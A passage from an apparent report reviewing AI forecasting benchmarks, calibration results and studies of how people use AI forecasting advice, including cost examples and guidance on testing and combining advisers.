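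Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each would pass a significance test that ignored the other 525 forecasters, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks such a test is fair because others had singled out both before the analysis. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, than for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it ranked so high on mostly the same questions.

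ForecastBench also tests general-purpose models with and without showing them the price. On its index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse than the price alone.

Human forecasters also relied on the market price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A market price reflects what specialists among the traders know, so a generalist who starts from it benefits from their knowledge, as the models in the World Cup tests could from betting odds. A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence that a generalist can forecast well without specialists' knowledge.

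(The published index also drifts as the pool of questions changes. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and the outcomes were almost all the same.)

### FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a contest between AI systems, or bots, and human forecasters. Each season, ten professional forecasters, known as Pros and chosen for their records on Metaculus, answer some of the questions. In Spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions in 17 categories, from elections to space, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

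The main comparison is between the combined forecast of the ten Pros and that of ten leading bots. Metaculus picks those bots by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave 66%, the bots score about −9.5. Wilson (2026) published the latest figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1. The interval for that season is an estimate from the p-value.

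| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros until mid-2025, then closed nearly the whole gap by early 2026. In Summer 2026 the Pros led by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). But the results are also consistent with a lead of several points for either side, and the bots' improvement since the spring could easily be due to chance.

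Individual Pros still did better than individual bots in Summer 2026, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. This comparison favors the Pros, because each could learn from the other nine before finalizing a forecast. Combining all 274 Summer bots produced a score of −12.08 against the Pros, because the weaker bots made the median forecast less accurate.

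In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament where AI systems and people compete directly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a superforecaster who thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete, now considers it close to the best humans. He works with Preseen, a company that builds one of these systems, and he cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

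Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes a live comparison of forecasts from subject experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems. But its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has expert forecasts for only six main events, too few to show who is better calibrated.

### General-purpose models and forecasting systems

Most of the top AI entrants are forecasting systems, which surround a model with software that *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls a "scaffold". Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

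In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind these systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. Metaculus had estimated in May that a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Its top five systems beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, and the best plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the systems' lead equaled roughly 6 to 12 months of progress, which is consistent with Alexander's estimate.

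Metaculus runs the plain models in this comparison as bots, giving each a news search and a standard prompt and combining five forecasts. One of these bots finished first in early 2025 and another second a few months later, but in Spring 2026 the best came 18th. Part of the decline came from Metaculus keeping its bots fixed all season while other developers could switch to newer models. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 against the other Metaculus bots, compared with 4.6 without it, a gap about as large as the gain from a scaffold.

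In a Metaculus survey about systems from late 2025, developers who won prizes reported using an average of 1.75 research sources and about 28 model calls per question, compared with 1 source and 7 calls for the others. Most winners (86%) combined several forecasts, and 34% looked up similar questions that had already resolved, which none of the others did. Winners who carefully calculated base rates scored higher than other winners.

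Winners who capped their forecasts, for example at 98%, also scored higher. Under the scoring rule, raising a forecast from 98% to 99.9% gains about 2 points if the event happens and loses about 300 if it doesn't. Capping limits the loss from an occasional confident mistake, such as misreading a question, but doesn't improve the forecaster's knowledge.

These correlations come from a few dozen developers and may reflect how careful the developers were in general. When Metaculus repeated the survey in Spring 2026, no feature was significant after correction for 33 tests. The strongest feature was the use of GPT-5.4, a newer general-purpose model.

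The systems are generalists that research each question thoroughly, and none of these additions trains them in a particular subject. De Neufville thinks their main advantage is the amount they can read. Preseen's system, for instance, worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

### Accuracy by subject

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 25 questions in each of six subjects, with and without news articles. The questions were about events in the first half of 2025, which had already happened but came after the models' training data ended. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models, and GPT-5's expected calibration error (ECE).

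| Subject | Correct, no news | Correct, with news | GPT-5's ECE, no news | GPT-5's ECE, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.20 | 0.14 |

News improved the models' forecasts in finance and sports but made them worse in entertainment and technology. Karkar and Chopra describe one model that correctly thought tariffs on China were unlikely to pass 150% by the end of June, then forecast that they would after reading headlines about possible tariffs. In another question, "MATS" meant an academic program, but the model changed its answer because most of the articles were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, a mistake that a person who knew the program would not make.

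The calibration results are less reliable than the accuracy results. With 25 questions in five equal bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.17 by chance, so most of the differences in GPT-5's column mean little. The other models' scores have a more basic problem. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, its Brier score could not have been above 0.34. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a confidence, and the model probably gave its confidence in "no", which Karkar and Chopra scored as the probability of "yes".

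### Extreme outcomes

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable general-purpose models were worse at forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as cases in an epidemic. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model saw the early figures without labels and forecast five percentiles of the outcome, from the 10th to the 90th. In the table, a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

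| Data | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that reverse | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth that reverses | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 periods of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

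The stronger models were better at detecting the growth but extended it too far. They raised the top of their ranges steeply and barely moved the bottom. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

This error may not affect a Brier score at all. Suppose two models both give a 70% chance that cases will pass 2,000, and the outcome is 3,000. Both get a Brier score of 0.09. But if one model's 90th percentile is 10,000 and the other's is 1,000,000, the second model has given a hospital a far worse idea of what to prepare for. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 700 for the first model and 99,700 for the second. On a set of simulated strategy games, Merrill and colleagues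 found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range forecasts of the corresponding quantities.

Subject knowledge helped, but not reliably. When the researchers named the country and start date of the COVID-19 data, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39, though the models may have memorized the case counts. Telling the models that the measles data described a communicable disease also weakened the effect, without identifying any data they could have memorized. But naming the data made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Like many human experts, they had the relevant knowledge but didn't widen or shift their ranges to match.

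Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had reversed, which makes the problem look more common than it is. The measles data are a fairer sample because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962. The effect was absent for influenza, which grows less explosively. The researchers work at the institute that runs ForecastBench, and the institute plans to add questions that ask for ranges.

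### What an overall score hides

A system can be badly calibrated in one subject and still rank near the top. FutureEval's 99 shared questions in Spring 2026 averaged about six per category. A system that always said 90% in one category when 70% was right, and made no errors elsewhere, would lose about 15 points per question in that category but less than 1 point on its overall average, well inside that season's margin of error of 3.6 points.

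Errors in different subjects can also cancel out. If a system says 80% in two subjects, and events happen 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, its overall calibration will look perfect. Human crowds seem to have the same problem. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), forecasts on about a million questions across four platforms were well calibrated overall, but were consistently biased in some of the most consequential subjects.

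A ranking also may not hold for kinds of questions it doesn't include. Alexander reports that about a year before his November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, but neither ForecastBench's overall score nor FutureEval's measures them separately.

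## Studies of forecasting advice and the choice of an AI adviser

The contests score a system's own forecasts, but most people who ask an AI for a probability will treat it as advice and make up their own minds. How much the advice helps depends on both its quality and how they use it.

### A helpful assistant and an overconfident one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large trial, run in November 2023. The researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean and the price of a dollar in rubles. Each person had one of three chatbots to consult. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which is now long out of date. The researchers told one to reason like a superforecaster and the other to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group's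 chatbot was a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no forecasts (control) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting prompt | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident prompt | 0.64 | 0.47 |

(The unit is the standard deviation of the control group's errors on each question.)

Over all six questions, the two forecasting assistants helped about equally. The Bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, and many answers were wrong by several orders of magnitude, perhaps because people gave the price of a bitcoin instead. Users of the overconfident assistant tended to enter much larger numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct value. Leaving out this question makes sense, but the researchers decided to try that only after seeing the data.

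The overconfident assistant helped partly because people didn't simply copy it. When the researchers asked the assistants directly about the refugees, the overconfident one's forecast was 471% too high and the other's was 20% too high. Yet people with the overconfident assistant were about as accurate on that question as the control group. Schoenegger and his co-authors suspect that talking through numbers and uncertainty was useful in itself.

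The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that people forecast better with an assistant than alone. Participants also gave single numbers, so the trial doesn't show whether advice changed anyone's calibration.

### Advisers that sound confident or specialized

Later experiments suggest that people resist bad advice less well when the adviser argues for it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer quizzes that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasting questions while a persuader argued for one of two answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people gave that answer 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. The researchers' analysis of the wording suggests that Claude expressed more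 conviction. Claude's advantage shrank over the ten questions, as people learned that it was sometimes wrong.

People seem to need feedback to learn which AI assistants to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people five conversations with an AI assistant about science, logic and probability questions. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

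The study used quiz questions, but the result should worry anyone who uses AI for forecasts. Forecasting questions may take months or years to resolve, so most users are in the same position as the group that got no feedback.

Confident wording has a similar effect even without an argument. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time.

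There is much less evidence that people prefer an adviser because it sounds specialized. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager who forecasts things like the number of applications for a grant. They made a forecast, saw advice labeled as coming from the city's own decision-support system, an outside personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then revised their forecast. The researchers estimated how much weight each source got in the final forecast, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means copying it.

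The city's system got a weight of 0.65, and the other two got 0.55 each. The margins of error overlap widely, and the city's system ranked last on a second measure of reliance. Each label also appeared with different tasks. So the study gives no good evidence that a specialized label increases trust, though it's too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Convenience had a clearer effect in the same game. Players obtained the personal assistant's advice in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code to see it, and in 25% when the code had ten characters and there was a time limit. A specialized tool that takes extra steps to open may lose much of its value because people consult it less often.

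The style of advice also affects how people judge it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment in which financial advice keeps the same facts and recommendation but is written in the style of an AI, a certified planner or an online community. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compares the same three styles. When the advice had no source label, ratings of the AI and planner styles differed significantly on four of ten measures. But people may not act on these ratings.

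### Who follows the advice

Novices seem to lean on AI more than people who know the field. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with little investment expertise shifted their stated likelihoods by an average of 31.7 points after talking to an AI, compared with 20.3 for those with more. Whether this helps them depends on how good the AI's advice is. Professionals can also give AI advice too little weight. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) calls this well documented and cites research in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

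People also defer less when they are more confident. In a small experiment with reasoning puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. This is sensible for people whose confidence is calibrated, but it leads overconfident experts to ignore the adviser when they most need it.

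An underconfident AI adviser can sometimes improve its users' calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practiced with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. When the novices later worked without the AI, only the first group was better calibrated than before, with a miscalibration term that fell from 0.063 to about 0.04. The recalibrated probabilities were mostly close to 0% or 100%, which was too extreme for novices who were right only 70% of the time. The recalibrated probabilities are still better for making decisions with the AI.

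Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested people on real forecasting questions from Polymarket and afterward sorted those who had used an AI model into three groups by how they had worked with it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
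| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who used the model to check a guess did worse than someone who always says 50%, which suggests that they got reassurance instead of a test of their guess. This way of using AI is plausibly harmful, but the study is weak evidence for that because the groups are tiny, the researchers didn't assign people to them, and the best group also scored higher on reasoning ability, curiosity and intellectual humility. Even that group didn't beat the market.

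### What miscalibration costs

Suppose protecting a warehouse against a flood costs $10, and a flood does $100 of damage to an unprotected one. If the probability of a flood is p, doing nothing costs $100p on average, so protection is worth buying when p is above 10%. An adviser's errors cost the owner money only if they put the forecast on the wrong side of 10%.

| Adviser's forecast | True probability | What the owner does | Average cost | Cost of the best choice | Waste |
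|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Protects | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| 5% | 20% | Nothing | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 60% | 30% | Protects | $10 | $10 | $0 |

The 60% forecast is the furthest from the truth but causes no waste. A single figure such as ECE therefore can't show how much an adviser's miscalibration will cost the owner. The owner needs to know whether forecasts near 10% are right.

Miscalibration can also cancel the benefit of good discrimination. Suppose that floods hit 12% of warehouses. An owner who knows only this base rate protects all of them, at $10 each. An adviser with better information sorts them into two equal groups with true risks of 2% and 22%. Protecting only the second group costs an average of $6 per warehouse, including expected flood losses, which saves $4. But if the adviser puts the two risks at 12% and 40%, the owner will protect everything and lose the saving,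 unless the estimates are recalibrated.

### Four kinds of AI adviser

An organization can train a model on its own field, recalibrate a general-purpose model, use a forecasting system, or combine forecasts from several sources.

The main reason to train a specialist is to get better discrimination, which recalibration can't provide. Better discrimination kept the best biology specialist ahead of recalibrated general-purpose models. A small specialist also costs little to run. But the one-field experiments used about 5,000 to 96,000 questions with known answers, and few organizations have that many. The specialists' better discrimination mostly didn't carry over to neighboring fields. Models also go out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own analyses and other research, cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four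 years as the models' training data aged.

A specialist also learns the base rate of its training questions, which may be wrong for the questions people ask it. If the strength of the evidence hasn't changed, users can correct each forecast by multiplying its odds by the new base rate's odds and dividing by the old one's. For example, if a model learned from hypotheses of which half were true and people apply it where only 10% are, the new base rate's odds are one-ninth of the old one's. An 80% forecast has odds of 4 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9, or about 31%. The correction requires knowing the new base rate, which is hardest to know when things are changing fast.

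Recalibrating a general-purpose model costs the least, since it may need only 100 or so known outcomes. The organization can also switch to a better model when one comes out, though it should then refit the correction. The correction becomes inaccurate when base rates shift, as Platt scaling did on Kalshi's questions, and it can't supply knowledge of the field that the model lacks. Training a specialist model is worthwhile only if it outperforms the recalibrated general-purpose model.

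Sending patients' records or merger plans to an outside company's model is risky, but an organization can avoid this by running a model on its own computers. It can do so with a general-purpose model whose weights are public, so privacy is a weaker argument for specialist models than it may seem.

Forecasting systems have the best record on broad questions, and several are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They are also much cheaper than human forecasters. Alexander asked one for the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would take weeks and, Alexander estimates, cost tens of thousands of dollars. The agreement between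 the three forecasts is reassuring, but they may rest on similar evidence and can't be scored until 2040.

The price matters more for routine decisions. The adviser in the warehouse example saves the owner $4 per warehouse, so paying $8 for each forecast would lose money. The 15 best prizewinners in Metaculus's contest reported spending about $1.40 per question. Xu and colleagues warn that systems that read news and reports may use much more computing power than specialized statistical models without being more accurate or better calibrated. They also cite an audit of eight papers on such systems, none of which reported running costs. A web search can also reveal what an organization is planning.

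Unusual events are a problem for every option because there are few similar cases to learn from or test on. Alexander asked the same two systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centers, and got 1% and 2.2%. His movement is working for such a treaty. He decided that the systems aren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that this looked bad. He may be right, but anyone could dismiss an unwelcome forecast this way. It's better to decide which questions to trust an adviser on before seeing its answers.

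### Combining forecasts

Combining a forecast with a less accurate one can improve it. Suppose that on many questions the market price is 70%, a language model's forecast is 55%, and the events happen 67% of the time. The model is off by 12 points and the market by 3, but moving a fifth of the way from the market's figure to the model's gives 67%, which matches the actual rate. A combination helps whenever the disagreement between two forecasts predicts the better one's errors.

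Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether four open models, none of them among the strongest, could improve on outside forecasts for 4,974 questions. The outside forecasts came from markets, crowds or statistical models, and the researchers recalibrated them. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, but combining all the forecasts improved on the outside ones by 3.35% (interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The gain was small because the outside forecasts were already good. The models made the largest corrections where few people had traded or forecast.

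When the researchers showed a model the outside forecast before asking for its own, the gain from combining the two fell by about half. An organization should therefore collect each forecast separately and then combine them with weights based on past results. Cooke's method does this with human experts, and Mantic did it with its fine-tuned and general-purpose models.

Combining forecasts this way requires records of past forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues' program uses the outside forecast alone until 150 questions have resolved, and it recalibrates only once it has 150 past combined forecasts to learn from. A new combination will therefore have no advantage for some time, and someone has to maintain every part of it.

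### Testing an adviser on one's own questions

Published scores are based on other people's questions, so an organization should test an adviser on its own questions. The safest test is to record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Testing on past cases is quicker, but the outcomes must be newer than the model's training data, and the adviser must see only what people knew at the time. The test should compare the adviser with the base rate and a recalibrated general-purpose model. The organization should fit any correction on the earlier cases and score it on the later ones.

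Suppose an adviser has given 100 forecasts of 80%. If it is perfectly calibrated, the number of events that happen will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

Chance alone moves the observed rate by about 4 points either way, and by more than 8 points about one time in 20. The adviser is probably overconfident if only 70 of the events happen, but 77 would be almost no evidence either way.

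Reliably detecting a real gap takes more forecasts, because luck can also hide it. The table gives the number needed to find a statistically significant gap four times out of five.

| True rate behind forecasts of 80% | Forecasts of 80% needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 140 |
| 75% | About 530 |
| 77% | About 1,400 |

These are forecasts at a single level, so an adviser that spreads its forecasts evenly over ten levels would need ten times as many. Platt scaling needs fewer because it uses all the forecasts to estimate two numbers. Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases, since 100 loans in the same recession are closer to one test than to 100.

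Comparing Brier scores takes even longer. If one adviser correctly says 70% on every question and another says 80%, the first will score better by only 0.01 on average, and detecting that difference four times out of five takes about 660 questions. A small organization can expect to catch a badly calibrated adviser, but not to learn which of two decent ones is better.

### Training specialists or briefing generalists

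Organizations face the same choice with human forecasters. They often hire skilled generalists and brief them on the subject, but some researchers propose teaching specialists to forecast instead.

Supporters of this proposal argue that specialists already know which evidence to trust, and that this knowledge matters most in a fast-moving crisis. They say that generalists' early forecasts of the 2022 mpox outbreak ignored countries where the disease was already endemic. Specialists also sit in the meetings where people make decisions, often with confidential information. And many important forecasts are never written down as questions that an outside forecaster could answer.

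The case for briefing generalists is that their forecasting skill is already proven and works across subjects. They can often learn what a question requires in hours. An organization may need forecasts on 20 subjects, and training specialists in all of them would be slow. Specialists also have less reason to take part, since a wrong public forecast can damage a reputation built on something other than forecasting.

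The evidence on training favors the proposal. In the Good Judgment Project, one hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, whereas learning a field such as epidemiology takes far longer. The Canadian intelligence analysts show that specialists who regularly put numbers on their forecasts can be well calibrated. But the Good Judgment Project's volunteers chose to forecast in their free time, and busy specialists may gain less from training. Supporters of the proposal admit that they know of no direct evidence that trained specialists would do better.

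A fair test would randomly assign specialists to forecasting training and generalists to a briefing, give both groups the same time, and score them on the same questions. It would also have to control their use of AI. If ten specialists consult the same model before forecasting, the average of their forecasts counts the model's answer ten times, so the test would partly measure the model.
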